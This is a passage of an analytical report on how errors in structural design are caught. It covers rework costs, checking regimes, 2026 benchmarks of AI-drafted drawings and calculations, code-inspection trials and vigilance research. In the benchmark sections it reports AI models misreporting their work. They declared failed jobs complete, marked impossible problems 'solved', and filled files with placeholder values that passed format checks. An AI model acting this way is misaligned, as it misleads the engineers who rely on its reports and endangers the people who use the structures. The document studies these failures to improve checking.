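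Selection affects the Irish cases as much as the Dutch ones. A disaster such as the 2018 collapse of a Florida footbridge will appear in any collection of failures, while a similar mistake that a colleague corrects before the drawings go out will usually leave no public record. Failure records therefore omit most of the errors that checks caught, so they cannot show what share of errors checking catches, however many cases they contain.

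### What it costs to put errors right

Many errors get past the design office without causing a failure. Love and colleagues say that contractors, subcontractors and manufacturers find most of the errors in design documents before or during construction. In effect, builders perform one more check, and the cost of correcting the errors they find is another record of design errors. Estimates of that cost vary enormously.

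*Design Error Costs in Construction Projects* (Lopez and Love, 2012) reports questionnaire estimates for 139 projects. Design errors had a mean direct cost of 6.85% of the contract value and a mean indirect cost of 7.36%. These costs did not vary significantly with project type or procurement method.

Love has since examined one contractor's actual costs. The American Society of Civil Engineers, reporting the study in 2026, said that field rework (correcting work on site that doesn't meet the requirements) cost the contractor an average of 0.38% of contract value before completion. On the same $10 million contract, that would be $38,000, one-eighteenth of the survey's direct cost. Even on the contractor's worst project, the figure was 3.67%, little more than half of the survey's average.

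One reason for the gap is that survey respondents reported what they thought errors cost. Lopez and Love describe the results as practitioners' perceptions and say that actual costs remain relatively unexplored. A person who has spent months arguing over one bad set of drawings may well overestimate the typical cost.

Company records can instead understate rework costs. ASCE reports that the contractor's had been "underreported by 300%", which presumably means that the true costs were three or four times those recorded, since costs cannot literally be underreported by more than 100%. The 0.38% is the corrected figure, but it leaves out repairs after completion, for which the contractor had no data. Its quality managers estimated that these cost about as much again, which would bring the average to 0.76%.

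The two studies also measured different things. Field rework can result from client changes and defective materials as well as design errors, so design errors account for only part of the 0.38%. But a design error can also cost money that never appears in a contractor's rework account. The designer has to redo the drawings, the client may pay for the delay, and both may pay lawyers. The contractor may also bill the client for some of the extra building work as a contract change instead of recording it as rework.

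Definitions of these costs differ throughout the literature. ASCE mentions earlier estimates of up to 12.4% of contract value for change orders and quality problems combined. Love and colleagues cite a 1992 estimate that errors in contract documents alone can add 5% to a project's contract value. Terwel refers to failure costs of more than 10% of the Dutch industry's annual turnover. The 0.38% is the most believable of these figures for what a contractor spends on correcting work on site, because it comes from actual costs. However, it covers only one contractor and is a poor guide to the total cost of design errors to everyone involved.

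The cost of rework also doesn't show how many errors were made, since the $38,000 could pay for fixing one misplaced wall or forty small mistakes. But a firm that starts using AI drafts could track rework as an early sign of trouble, because site staff find these errors within months, while a collapse may take decades. The firm would need to record the causes of rework separately and wait until it had many projects to compare. Rework on the contractor's projects ranged from 0.01% to 3.67%, so if the average doubled to 0.76%, a typical project would still look normal.

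### Records of errors that checkers caught

Germany is a promising place to look for counts of caught errors, because engineers working on behalf of the state check many designs there. *Vier-Augen-Prinzip erhöht die Sicherheit am Bau* (Hennecke, 2021) explains that the building authorities use independent private engineers whom the state has approved. Candidates need at least ten years' professional experience and must prove their theoretical knowledge to a state commission. Approved engineers continue to design their own structures, which keeps them in touch with practice. On each job they certify that the structural calculations are correct and complete and that the builder has followed them. The authority relies on this certification when it allows people to use the building.

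Hennecke, vice-president of the checking engineers' federation, argues that the system makes buildings safer and reports that visitors from countries with lighter regulation come to ask how it works. Some in the industry see the checkers as an obstacle. Hennecke does not say how many errors checkers find, which would help to settle the disagreement.

Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt's *Prüfverzeichnis über die ausgeführten Prüfaufträge und erteilten Bescheinigungen* (2025) sets out the register that every approved structural checker in the state of Hesse must submit each year. The register is a spreadsheet with 27 columns, including the difficulty of the structure on a five-class scale, the dates of the commission and the final report, the fees, the number of site visits, and the hours billed for checking. It has a column for remarks but none for errors found.

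This register would be much more useful if checkers also entered the number of errors they found. Researchers could then compare long and short checks of structures in the same class and see whether the number of errors found levels off with time, as the exponential curve predicts. The comparison would need care, because checkers probably spend longer on bad designs. The register also counts only billed hours, so a job with a fee based on the value of the building may show few hours or none.

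German engineers have published individual examples of errors in designs. *Influence of human error on structural reliability* (Brehm, Hertle and Wetzel, 2017) assesses how much human errors in original designs would have reduced the structures' reliability. *Qualifications and Internal Checks versus Independent Proof of Structural Design* (2017) uses cases from the practice of a checking engineer in the Dresden area to discuss whether internal checks can replace independent ones. Such examples can show that a check found a serious error, but not how often that happens.

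The Dutch voluntary reports count caught errors, but nobody knows how many designs people checked to find them. CROSS has a similar limit. Duckenfield also notes that CROSS has no standard format for reports, which makes them hard to add up.

Inspection records for building equipment are more informative because they also count the systems without defects, which gives a defect rate that can be tracked over time. TÜV-Verband's *Baurechtsreport* (2026), from the association of Germany's technical inspection bodies, found substantial defects in just over one in three emergency power systems, compared with one in four two years earlier. The rise could reflect either worse equipment or stricter inspection, and the report covers installed machines rather than design documents. Inspectors also can't count the defects they miss, so even these records don't give a detection rate.

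Two people can estimate how many errors a document contains by checking the same uncorrected copy separately and comparing their lists. Suppose the first finds 24 errors, the second finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. The first checker found 16 of the second's 20, which suggests that the first checker found 80% of all the errors. If so, the document contained about 30 errors, and the two checkers together found 28.

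This works only if the checkers miss errors independently. With the earlier mix of easy errors (95% found) and hard ones (55% found), the true detection rate is 75%, but the estimate from the overlap between the lists would be 80%. If there were errors that neither checker could find, the estimate would be further off.

Ordinary practice rarely produces two such lists. The designer normally corrects the errors a colleague finds before sending the document to an outside checker, so those errors cannot appear on the checker's list. To measure its detection rate, an office would have to send the uncorrected version to both.

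## Tests of drawings, calculations and reports drafted by AI

A tester who already knows the right answers can count the errors in a document, whereas two checkers who compare the errors they found can only estimate the total. Researchers published many tests with known answers for AI-drafted engineering work in 2026. The results date quickly, because models released in September could draw things that no earlier model could.

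### An architect's test of 13 models

In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, the architect Gallagher (2026) asked 13 AI models to draw a complete construction set for a simple new house. Gallagher gave every model the same prompt and the same folder of files, which held rough concept sketches of the house and, as a reference, a construction set Gallagher had drafted some years earlier for a different house. The sketches contained enough information for an experienced drafter to work from. The models drew the sheets directly, without computer-aided design (CAD) software.

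Claude Opus 3, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, refused to draw anything. Most models from 2025 and early 2026 produced simple, cartoonish drawings. No model released before September 2026 drew the floor plans without significant errors in the basic layout. Only Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, got the dual-pitch roof right. Grok 4.7, also released in September, did badly.

Gallagher gave the worst models no feedback, some of the others a little, and Opus 5.5 the most, because its first draft was the best. Opus 5.5 received a number of written comments and then two rounds of redlines, the corrections a senior architect marks on a junior's drawings. The first draft had errors at the edges of the roof, for example, which the model fixed after Gallagher marked them. Gallagher judged the final set good enough to get a building permit.

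One expert's review of one simple house is enough to show that this is now possible, but not how often it would work or how well it would work for a hospital. The verdict also applies to Opus 5.5 with Gallagher's help, and some of the other recent models might have come closer with the same help. The comparison was not blind, because Gallagher knew which model had drawn each set and had personally corrected the winner. An architect's opinion that a set would get a permit is also weaker evidence than a building department's approval, and even approval doesn't prove that the drawings are free of errors.

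The redlines matter more for checking than the verdict does. The best of the 13 drafters still needed a skilled architect to review its drawings at least twice, and the phrase "a number of written comments" does not give an error rate.

### Structural calculations

Calculations are easier to mark. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, set 52 standard mechanics problems, such as the buckling of a heated column. Two independent methods had to agree on every answer before it went into the key, and a program marked the replies. Of the 13 models tested on these problems, 11 solved at least 45. Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 52.

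Yang and Wang then wrote 25 harder problems in which two kinds of behaviour interact, such as a beam that lifts off the ground at one end. The models' scores ranged from 0 to 25. Models with middling scores mostly erred by using a textbook shortcut that didn't apply. In one example, a shortcut for a curved strip gets the critical force right to within 0.3% but the bending moment at the clamped end wrong by 68%, so a checker who tested only the force would pass the answer.

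To test how models handle a wrong number in a brief, Yang and Wang wrote 30 pairs of problems. The problems in each pair differed only in one value or assumption, which made one of them physically impossible. In one pair, a gauge reading shows the end of a beam moving down when it must move up. Every reply had to end with a status, "solved" or "cannot solve". Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30 impossible versions. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and the older Opus 5 together let through 12 out of 90. In 11 of the 12, the model mentioned the contradiction and answered a corrected problem, but still reported the original as solved. An engineer who reads the whole reply will notice this, but one who reads only the status and the numbers may not. In five cases, the correction appeared only in the running text.

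Those three models did worse on simpler problems. They let through 23 of 60 faulty versions, and in 12 of these the reply never stated the flaw.

The rejection rate is also unstable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a retest about a day later with the same prompts. When the reply form included "flawed" as a status and asked for the type of defect, Opus 5 rejected all 30. With the same form, however, Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 of the valid problems instead of 29.

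These tests used only text and allowed no software. In an office, the engineer would build a computer model of the structure, which creates more opportunities for error. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 50 standard jobs of this kind, including frames, trusses and beams. A run passed only if every required item was right, including the geometry, the loads and the calculated response. With generic instructions, the AI models produced a structural model in 87% of runs but passed every check in only 22%. With specialised instructions and built-in validation, 83% of runs passed, and the best AI model reached 97%. The error rate therefore depends heavily on the instructions and validation used with the AI, so one firm may get far more errors than another from the same AI model.

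In April, *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms* reported that GPT-5.2 had failed every problem in two commercial analysis programs, SAP2000 and ETABS. Some of the files caused an immediate import error, which is harmless because nobody can build from a file that doesn't open. Another script left out some of the points where members meet, which is more worrying if the script runs.

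### Questions about building codes

*Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code, with questions modelled on the official professional examination. The proprietary models got about 80–90% of the multiple-choice questions right. When the models had to write out answers, human experts rated their accuracy at 50–70%, and most answers had major issues.

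An engineer writing a compliance report has no list of options to choose from, so the lower figure is the relevant one. A firm that tested a model with multiple-choice questions would greatly overestimate the quality of the model's reports.

### Revising a set of drawings

The most informative test of drawings is *CivilCADBench*, by Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), which uses 232 pages of real bridge and tunnel drawings. A model answers questions about the drawings, redraws printed pages as editable files, and produces new sheets. The test compares each AI-drafted file with the designer's own. The table gives scores out of 100 for three OpenAI models; the first is an older version of the second.

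| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about one sheet | 72 | 92 | 93 |
| Redraw the dimensions on a page | 45 | 93 | 95 |
| Redraw the lines on the right layers | 41 | 59 | 60 |
| Repeat values that several sheets share | 32 | 83 | 85 |
| Write the values that a design change alters | 40 | 49 | 48 |

A layer is a label in the drawing file that lets an engineer select all the lines of one kind, such as the reinforcement, and hide or edit them at once. A drawing with lines on the wrong layers still prints correctly, so the mistake causes trouble only when somebody edits the file.

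The bottom row matters more for safety. Designers often make a new sheet by adapting an old one, and Zheng and colleagues built 19 tasks from real examples of this. If a slab widens from 325 to 350 centimetres, for example, the model has to work out which bar counts, lengths and totals change. Redrawing went from poor to nearly perfect between the two versions of Sol, but revising barely improved. The best models removed about four-fifths of the outdated values but wrote only about half of the new ones correctly. An unchanged copy of the old sheet would have scored 6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's revisions.

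In one task, GPT-6 Astra revised the reinforcement for the cap of a bridge abutment. It got three of the five bar types right, but made one 7,902 millimetres long instead of 8,712 and wrongly left the other unchanged, so every total was wrong. A bar 9% too short looks ordinary in a schedule, and de Haan's simulated supervisor passed believable errors of this kind.

The scores measure agreement with the designer's file, not whether the structure would stand up. A wrong layer name and a bar that is too short both lower the score, although only the short bar could weaken the structure.

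### CAD models that look right

Results for AI-generated mechanical parts depend on what the test measures. *CADMAGEDDON* (2026) lists shape-overlap scores of up to 0.963 for leading models that rebuild parts from images, where 1 is a perfect match. But when *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) used simulation to check whether AI-designed parts met their engineering requirements, only one setup produced any that passed the strict test, and it needed retries. That test was done in May with models that are now old.

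*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) scores both shape and specified dimensions. The three researchers work for gNucleus AI, a company with an interest in the field. The best system tested, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code tool, averaged 61% over 100 tasks and 85% on the 40 that start from an engineering drawing. These percentages are average marks, not the share of parts that were right. The marking is strict, and a part whose volume is off by 1% gets no credit for volume.

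*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined fewer cases in detail, all from GPT-6 Astra. Three of the drawings described products with several parts. One product could be assembled, one had parts that overlapped, and one could not be assembled. In another test, all 12 designs met every listed requirement, but there were gaps where pieces should have joined and drive components that nothing held in place. The list didn't say that pieces must join or that components must be held in place, presumably because a human designer would take this for granted. Zou and colleagues also found errors that barely affected a part's appearance but stopped it from working.

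They then changed dimensions in the six models that were sound enough to edit. Of 60 changes, 52 worked. In one failure, making a housing deeper closed up its holes.

GPT-6 Astra inspected and revised its own work, sometimes for hours. Some revisions helped and others added errors, so a long self-check does not guarantee a better result.

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks in professional engineering software. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100. It declared the job complete in 74% of its failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 87%. In one final report, the model stated that the work met every requirement, although a mounting hole did not match the circuit board. The weaker Gemini 3.7 Flash more often ran out of time and left the work unfinished, which is easy to notice. Together with the overall scores, these shares imply that about 40% of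 Opus 5's runs and half of GPT-5.6 Sol's were failures presented as finished work, compared with about 30% of Gemini's, even though the two stronger models did more good work overall.

*PhysDesignBench* (2026) gives a similar picture for open-ended physics designs, where 70 of 176 final submissions were invalid or ineligible.

### AI and engineers on the same jobs

Only one of these tests, *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), compares AI with working engineers. It uses eight jobs that practitioners had already completed, such as calibrating a model of a building's heat flow and forecasting when people would be in it. With a carefully written request, AI agents averaged 78 points out of 100 and the engineers averaged 84. The agents met every pass mark in 79% of runs and the engineers in 100%. An agent took 9 minutes on average, while the engineers reported between 8 and 160 hours per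 job.

The test included a job only if the engineer's own result passed, so the engineers' perfect record was guaranteed. The 6-point gap is also misleading. The engineers scored just 27 and 56 on two jobs because the pass marks were close to their results. On the other six jobs, the engineers must have averaged about 98 and the agents at most about 90.

Of the 143 agent runs, 30 failed. An AI grader attributed 11 failures to the computing environment, 9 to execution mistakes such as wrong units or misread data, 6 to a weak method and 4 to runs that never finished. When the agents worked from the engineers' original, vaguer requests, only 5% of runs passed. In most of the failures, the agents had done reasonable work but delivered it in the wrong form. Engineers took a median of 65 minutes to write a complete request, which is short compared with the job itself but should be counted in the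 time an AI draft takes.

The most troubling failures occurred when agents lacked the tools they needed. On a job to collect weather data, some agents had no internet connection, and nine runs filled the files with placeholder values that passed the format checks. On another job, eight runs delivered substitute results instead of the required simulation. Jiang and colleagues write that "Stronger models make failure less visible" and worry that engineers will check less as the models improve. That worry is a reasonable guess rather than a measured result, since their test didn't include anyone checking the files.

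### Comparison with a junior engineer

AI probably makes fewer slips than a person in standard calculations. Stewart's survey of short design tasks found an average error rate of 1.63%. If each of the 52 standard problems took ten such tasks, a person with that error rate would get about 44 of them right before any check, while the four best models got all 52. Ten is an assumption, but the person would still score lower with fewer tasks per problem. Even in 2025, *Toward Engineering AGI* found pure arithmetic errors in at most 9% of cases. The models much more often lacked engineering knowledge or broke a stated constraint.

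The remaining errors are therefore mostly wrong assumptions, missed changes and mismatches, which a checker cannot find by repeating the arithmetic. But these tests cannot show whether people find AI errors harder to spot, because computer programs did nearly all the marking.

People who have corrected AI drafts report mixed impressions. Gallagher found redlining Opus 5.5's drawings surprisingly routine and thought many of the flaws resembled those of a talented but inexperienced person. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026) is a particle detector study that a physicist developed with an AI. The physicist had to correct a factor-of-two error, a circular argument and some mismatched technologies. A junior engineer might make any of these mistakes but would seldom produce a full set of polished sheets in an afternoon, so a senior engineer can no longer use neatness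 to judge how carefully the work was done.

Repetition is the best-measured difference, and it can help or harm. In *Buildrix*, when the engineer who supplied a job on heat pumps also supplied a working method, 15 of 18 agent runs followed it step by step and reproduced its score. But the method overlooked one way the pump operates in cold weather, and a firm that put such a method in its standard instructions would get the same omission in every document. Different models can also miss the same kind of problem. Of the 12 impossible problems that Anthropic's three models let through, eight were versions of the beam with the contradictory gauge.

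Other AI errors change from one run to the next. GPT-6 Sol solved 16 of the 25 harder mechanics problems in all three runs and 24 in at least one. Comparing the runs would have revealed an error in eight of the other nine. Asking a junior engineer the same question three times helps less, because someone who misunderstands a formula will usually misunderstand it again the next day. Running a model three times costs little, but someone still has to decide which answer is right.

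None of these studies counts errors per deliverable for AI and human drafters on the same job. *Buildrix* comes closest, but it scores results and compares the agents with only one engineer on each job. *CivilCADBench* cannot make the comparison because it uses the designer's file as the answer key, so a model that corrected the designer's mistake would lose points. The choice of answer key can matter. On the heat pump job, eleven agent runs noticed the cold-weather mode that the engineer had missed, and they outscored the engineer only because the marking used measured data instead of the engineer's answer.

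## Experiments on people checking calculations, designs and code

Researchers can also test people using known answers, either by setting a design task and counting the wrong results or by planting errors in a finished calculation and counting how many a checker finds. People wrote all the work in the experiments described here, so the results are a baseline and may not apply to checking AI drafts.

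### Errors in short design tasks

Much of this research on structural design was done in Australia with the cooperation of many practising engineers, according to the overview *Structural Design and Design Checking*. Melchers began with 423 engineering students. Ren and colleagues report that the students looked up values in tables, did calculations and ranked numbers. *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) lists the error rates from that work. It also gives an error rate for reading design charts, taken from earlier surveys of professional engineers.

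| Task | Error rate | Roughly one error in |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a table | 1.26% | 79 attempts |
| Calculate, one step | 1.28% | 78 attempts |
| Pick the right value from a ranked table | 1.35% | 74 attempts |
| Read a value off a design chart | 2.00% | 50 attempts |
| Calculate, five steps | 6.40% | 16 attempts |

A calculation counted as wrong if the result was more than 2.5% off, and a chart reading if it was more than 3% off. The error rate for calculations rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Calculating the bending moment in the office beam takes three steps (multiply the load by the span, multiply by the span again, divide by eight), so about one student in 26 would get it wrong.

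Stewart later surveyed 25 design tasks of similar complexity and found an average error rate of 0.0163, or one error in 61 attempts. The worked example with 40 checking hours uses this rate. Stewart also fitted three formulas to the results, and Ren and colleagues report that a beta-binomial distribution fitted best. This distribution lets the error rate vary instead of giving every attempt the same risk, so errors bunch together. An office that averages three errors per package will have more packages with no errors, and more with many, than chance alone would produce. A checker who finds several errors in the first few pages therefore has good reason to look for more.

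Melchers (1989), in *Human Error in Structural Design Tasks*, tested whether error rates from small tasks like these can predict the errors in a larger one. The study fed the rates into a model of the larger task and compared the model's output with what people produced when they did that task. The two agreed reasonably well, which gives some support for estimating the errors in a package by multiplying the number of tasks by an error rate, at least for routine work.

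The rates are less useful as a standard for AI to beat. Most come from students, and software now does much of the arithmetic and many of the look-ups. Stewart's model also covers only slips, not deliberate choices that turn out to be wrong, such as an unsuitable combination of loads.

Later models aren't independent confirmation either. De Haan and colleagues took their error probabilities from a method for operators of industrial equipment, then halved them after comparing them with Stewart's figures for design tasks.

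The Australian programme also identified passages in design codes that practitioners tend to misinterpret. Checking may not catch the resulting errors, because a checker may well misread the same ambiguous clause in the same way.

### Planted errors in wind-load calculations

The Australian researchers asked practising structural engineers to check a set of wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame that contained several planted errors. They then examined how often the engineers found each error, and whether this was related to the error's size, its effect on the design, or the time the engineers spent checking.

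An error's size can be quite different from its effect on the design. If someone enters the span of the office beam as 6.7 metres instead of 7.2, the span is 7% too low, but the bending moment is 13% too low because the formula squares the span. A checker who does a rough calculation of the final answer therefore has a larger error to notice than one who reads the input line by line.

The models of checking that others had proposed were too simple to fit the results. Under the exponential curve, for instance, a misplaced decimal point is as likely to be found as a slightly wrong coefficient, so the curve's predicted number of escaped errors is not a reliable forecast.

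Stewart and Melchers based their models of detailed independent checks and overview checks on surveys of practising engineers. They based their model of self-checks on undergraduates who reassessed their own exam answers. The students had less experience than practising designers, and nothing would be built from their answers.

This especially weakens the conclusion from the cost model in *Optimization of structural design checking*, which favoured a thorough self-check plus an overview check for most structures. Any such comparison depends on an estimate of how well designers check their own work, and the experimental evidence on that is the weakest of the three.

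### One reader or two

Software researchers have larger samples. Hatton (2008), in *Testing the Value of Checklists in Code Inspections*, analysed 308 inspections from workshops. People working alone found about 53% of the faults on average, and pairs found 76%.

If two people who each find 53% miss faults independently, both will miss a given fault with probability 0.47 × 0.47, or 0.22. Together they should find

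1 − 0.47² = 78%

The second reader therefore added 23 percentage points out of a possible 25. This is better than the theory of hard and easy errors would predict. If half the faults had been easy, with an 80% chance of discovery, and half hard, with a 26% chance, one reader would still have found 53%, but two would have found only 71%. Either the faults in the workshops varied less in difficulty than this, or the two readers helped each other find faults that neither would have found alone.

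For an engineering office, a second reader of similar skill might therefore cut the number of missed errors roughly in half, from 47 in every 100 to 24. The gain should be smaller for a wrong assumption that both engineers learned at the same university, or for an omission that the brief doesn't reveal. A second reading also takes another engineer's time. Suppose an office has two checkers and two documents with 100 errors each. If each checker takes one document, they find about 106 errors in total. If both read the same document, they find 76 and leave the other document unread. When documents outnumber checkers, assigning two people to one document makes sense only where an error would do the most harm.

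The *Chemical Processing* article *Don't Let Design Errors Doom Your Project* gives a higher figure, citing *Juran's Quality Control Handbook* for the claim that human inspectors find 80% of defects. The article notes that quality assurance in engineering differs from that in production, so a general figure for inspectors is a poor substitute for a test on drawings or calculations. It advises against checking anything only once, even if inspectors do find 80% of defects.

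Checklists made no significant difference in Hatton's data, possibly because they only reminded programmers of faults they already knew to look for. Some checklists may still help. An item such as "add up the vertical reactions and compare them with the expected weight" requires a new calculation, while "check the loads" only requires more careful reading. But a firm that responds to a large increase in AI drafts by issuing a longer checklist has little reason to expect it to help much.

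### Team size on a live project

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, ran a randomised trial on a real project, with the deadlines and customers that workshop exercises lack. Developers at Lucent Technologies were writing a compiler for the software in telephone exchanges, and the trial covered 88 inspections over 18 months. Each time a developer finished a piece of code, usually about 300 lines, the researchers drew one, two or four reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces went to two separate teams.

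Single reviewers found fewer defects than pairs, and the researchers stopped using single reviewers after seven inspections because doing so was putting the project at risk. Four reviewers found no more defects than two did. Two people who inspected the same code in separate sessions found about as many defects as two who worked as a team, which suggests that the benefit of a pair comes mostly from the second reader and little from the discussion.

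The result for four reviewers is harder to explain. If each reviewer had found 53% of the defects independently, two would have found 78% and four 95%. That is about a fifth more defects, a difference that could fail to show up in a comparison of 13 inspections with 26, since some pieces of code contain far more defects than others. But at that rate, 36% of the defects that two reviewers found before their meeting should have been on both lists, and the median overlap was zero. Each reviewer was therefore probably finding much less than 53% of the defects, in which case two more reviewers should have helped a lot.

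Porter and colleagues suspect that the meetings were partly to blame. After reading the code separately, the reviewers met to decide which of their suspicions were real defects. Teams of four dismissed a larger share than teams of two, and may have dismissed some real defects. An engineering firm that adds reviewers should therefore keep each reviewer's original comments, including any the group drops.

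Since this was working software, nobody knew how many defects it contained, and the trial could compare only the number found per thousand lines. The researchers had hoped to estimate the total from the overlap between reviewers' lists, the method described earlier for two checkers with the same drawing, but they gave up because the lists often had nothing in common. A structural engineering office would probably have the same problem with short documents, and would need to use long ones or pool the results from many short ones.

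Only 13% of the issues the reviewers raised while preparing for a meeting were errors that affected how the program worked or how efficiently it ran. Many of the rest were about style or readability, and about half led to no change. Drawings attract many similar comments, on such things as line weights and the wording of notes. AI could help by producing drafts that follow the office's conventions, so that people can concentrate on the bars and the loads. But the number of comments would then be an even worse measure of how well people are checking, because a drop could mean either tidier drafts or less careful checking.

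### The calendar cost of a check

The inspections at Lucent took a median of 22 person-hours per thousand lines, or between six and seven person-hours for a typical piece of code. The median time from requesting an inspection to completing the repairs was 21 working days. Most of that time was waiting, because people had other work and had to find a time to meet, and the code's authors often put off the repairs until a quiet period.

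Porter and colleagues also tried having the author repair the first team's defects before a second team started. With two reviewers per team, the median time before the last meeting rose from about 10 working days to 20, with no clear gain in defects found. They had completed only four of these inspections when they stopped, so the exact delay is uncertain.

Structural checks usually follow a slow sequence in which a colleague of the designer checks the work, errors are corrected, and then an outside firm checks it. This order keeps the outside firm from spending time on errors that the designer's colleagues could have caught. But if there is already a queue at each stage, every additional check adds its own wait, even when the check itself takes an hour. Having two checkers work on the same version at the same time would avoid some of the delay.

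### Reading speed

At Lucent, reviewers generally read no more than 300 lines in a session of up to two hours, or at most 150 lines an hour if they use the full time.

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) provides the best evidence that limits on reading speed matter. Kemerer and Paulk analysed two datasets, covering 371 and 246 programs, from developers who had recorded their own time and defects. Reading speed significantly affected the share of defects that a review removed, even after adjusting for differences in developers' ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in code reviews and nearly two-thirds in design reviews.

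These developers were reviewing their own programs, so this is evidence about self-checks. They also chose their own pace, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. Reading slowly may help reviewers find more defects, but finding defects also slows them down because they have to stop and write each one down. A trial that assigned reading speeds at random would show whether slower reading helps.

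The direction of the effect is still believable, and it is the software research finding most relevant to a large increase in AI drafts. Suppose a reviewer who used to read 150 lines an hour receives three times as much code but no extra time. The reviewer now has to read 450 lines an hour, more than twice the recommended maximum. If the reviewer found 53% of the faults at the old speed, the exponential curve predicts 22% at the new one. The Australian results are a reason to distrust the precision of that prediction, but the reviewer will almost certainly miss more faults.

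Drawings have no equivalent speed limit, because a sheet with three typical beams and a sheet with forty different connections both count as one sheet. Bar schedules are more like code, because a checker works through them line by line. An office could record how many lines each checker covers in an hour and how many errors later turn up on site. For a calculation, the number of separate assumptions would probably be a better measure than the number of pages, especially when an AI model can easily fill any number of pages.

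### How structural engineers find errors

Experiments with planted errors measure how many errors people find, but show little about how they find them. Hanson's interviews with 35 engineers provide some of that information. The engineers described 67 specific errors and gave another 20 examples of common problems.

In 28 of the 67 cases (42%), engineers had found the mistake in their own work, and in the other 39 someone else had found it. Hanson notes that the people interviewed were mostly experienced engineers who spend much of their time reviewing, and that people may not like to talk about their own mistakes. Self-checks could therefore account for a larger share than they did in the sample. *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results* (Hanson, 2020), a fuller account of the same interviews, concludes that reviewers should share responsibility for quality control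 with the engineers who create the designs.

AI drafting could undermine this arrangement by removing the intermediate stages at which designers check their own work. The engineer who submits the draft can still work out the expected results separately, but this is now an extra task and easy to skip.

A checker can do some of the ten checks that Hanson recommends without knowing who produced the design or how. The total horizontal force at the supports must equal the total sideways load in each of two perpendicular directions. A beam's deflection must stay within the limit, which in Hanson's example is one inch for a span of 30 feet. The wind load on any face of the building must have a continuous path through the connections and bracing to the foundations. An office that receives many AI drafts should probably do these checks first.

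Other checks depend more on asking questions. For example, if most of the beams on a floor are the same size, a checker may ask why one is different. A human designer may answer that there is a water tank above it, which the checker can confirm on the architect's drawing. An AI model can also give a reason, but that reason may not be why it chose the beam. The checker then has to work out from the loads whether the beam should be different, which takes longer than confirming an explanation.

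Comparison with familiar designs is also a less reliable check on AI drafts. Hanson advises comparing the main members with those in similar projects. A writer in STRUCTURE magazine (2008) objected to this kind of advice, arguing that engineers tend to cling to old solutions, especially successful ones, and rule out alternatives too quickly. The objection is stronger for AI drafts, because a model trained on many existing designs can produce beams of a familiar size for a building that needs something else. Comparing them with past projects will then wrongly reassure the checker.

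Stewart's simulation of a concrete beam design shows which errors would get past someone who looks only for implausible results. The simulated designer rechecked earlier steps whenever a result fell outside broad limits. This removed 87% of calculation errors but only 30% of table look-up errors, because a calculation error can make a result wrong by a factor of a hundred, while a value from the next row of a table usually looks plausible. These percentages depend on the limits Stewart chose, which accepted any beam depth within 50% of the right one and were looser than an experienced engineer's would be.

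AI drafting probably most weakens the check that connection details match the assumptions in the analysis. If the analysis treats a joint as rigid, the drawing must show a joint that can't rotate. The checker therefore needs to know what the analysis assumed. A human designer can usually tell them, even if the calculation doesn't record it. The person who submits an AI draft may never have known, and the checker then has to work out the assumptions from the computer model, joint by joint. The office can avoid some of this work by requiring whoever submits a draft to list its main assumptions and confirm each one against the model. This leaves less time for producing drafts, but it takes less time than having the checker reconstruct the assumptions.

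## Experiments on attention, rare errors and trust in automation

The engineers who checked the wind-load calculations had several errors to find in one document. As AI drafts improve, a checker may instead read document after document containing almost no errors. Psychologists have studied similar work since the 1940s, mostly to help radar operators, airport screeners and radiologists. They have found that attention fades during long periods of monitoring, that people often miss things that rarely appear, and that people tend to accept a machine's answer even when the evidence contradicts it.

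### Watching for a skipped step

In the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens, although they were well trained and had good reason to pay attention. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review about tank crews.

Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes a test Mackworth designed. A person watched a pointer move around a blank white surface, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 steps, the pointer skipped a step, and the person had to report it. Sessions lasted up to two hours. People missed more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the session.

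This decline is called the vigilance decrement. Shalev describes it as drastic, but *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a drop of about 10% after half an hour and a slower decline after that. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. A 10% drop would lower a checker's detection rate from 80% to 72%, a loss of 8 percentage points, compared with the 25 points that the exponential curve predicts when an office halves a four-hour check. Code reviewers report fatigue, but declining attention within a session is probably a smaller problem than the shortage of time.

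The pace of the display matters more for AI drafting. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people detect fewer signals when events come faster, and their detection tends to decline more during the session, even when the share of events that are signals stays the same. Speeding up events this way is the closest laboratory equivalent to giving a checker more documents an hour with the same error rate in each.

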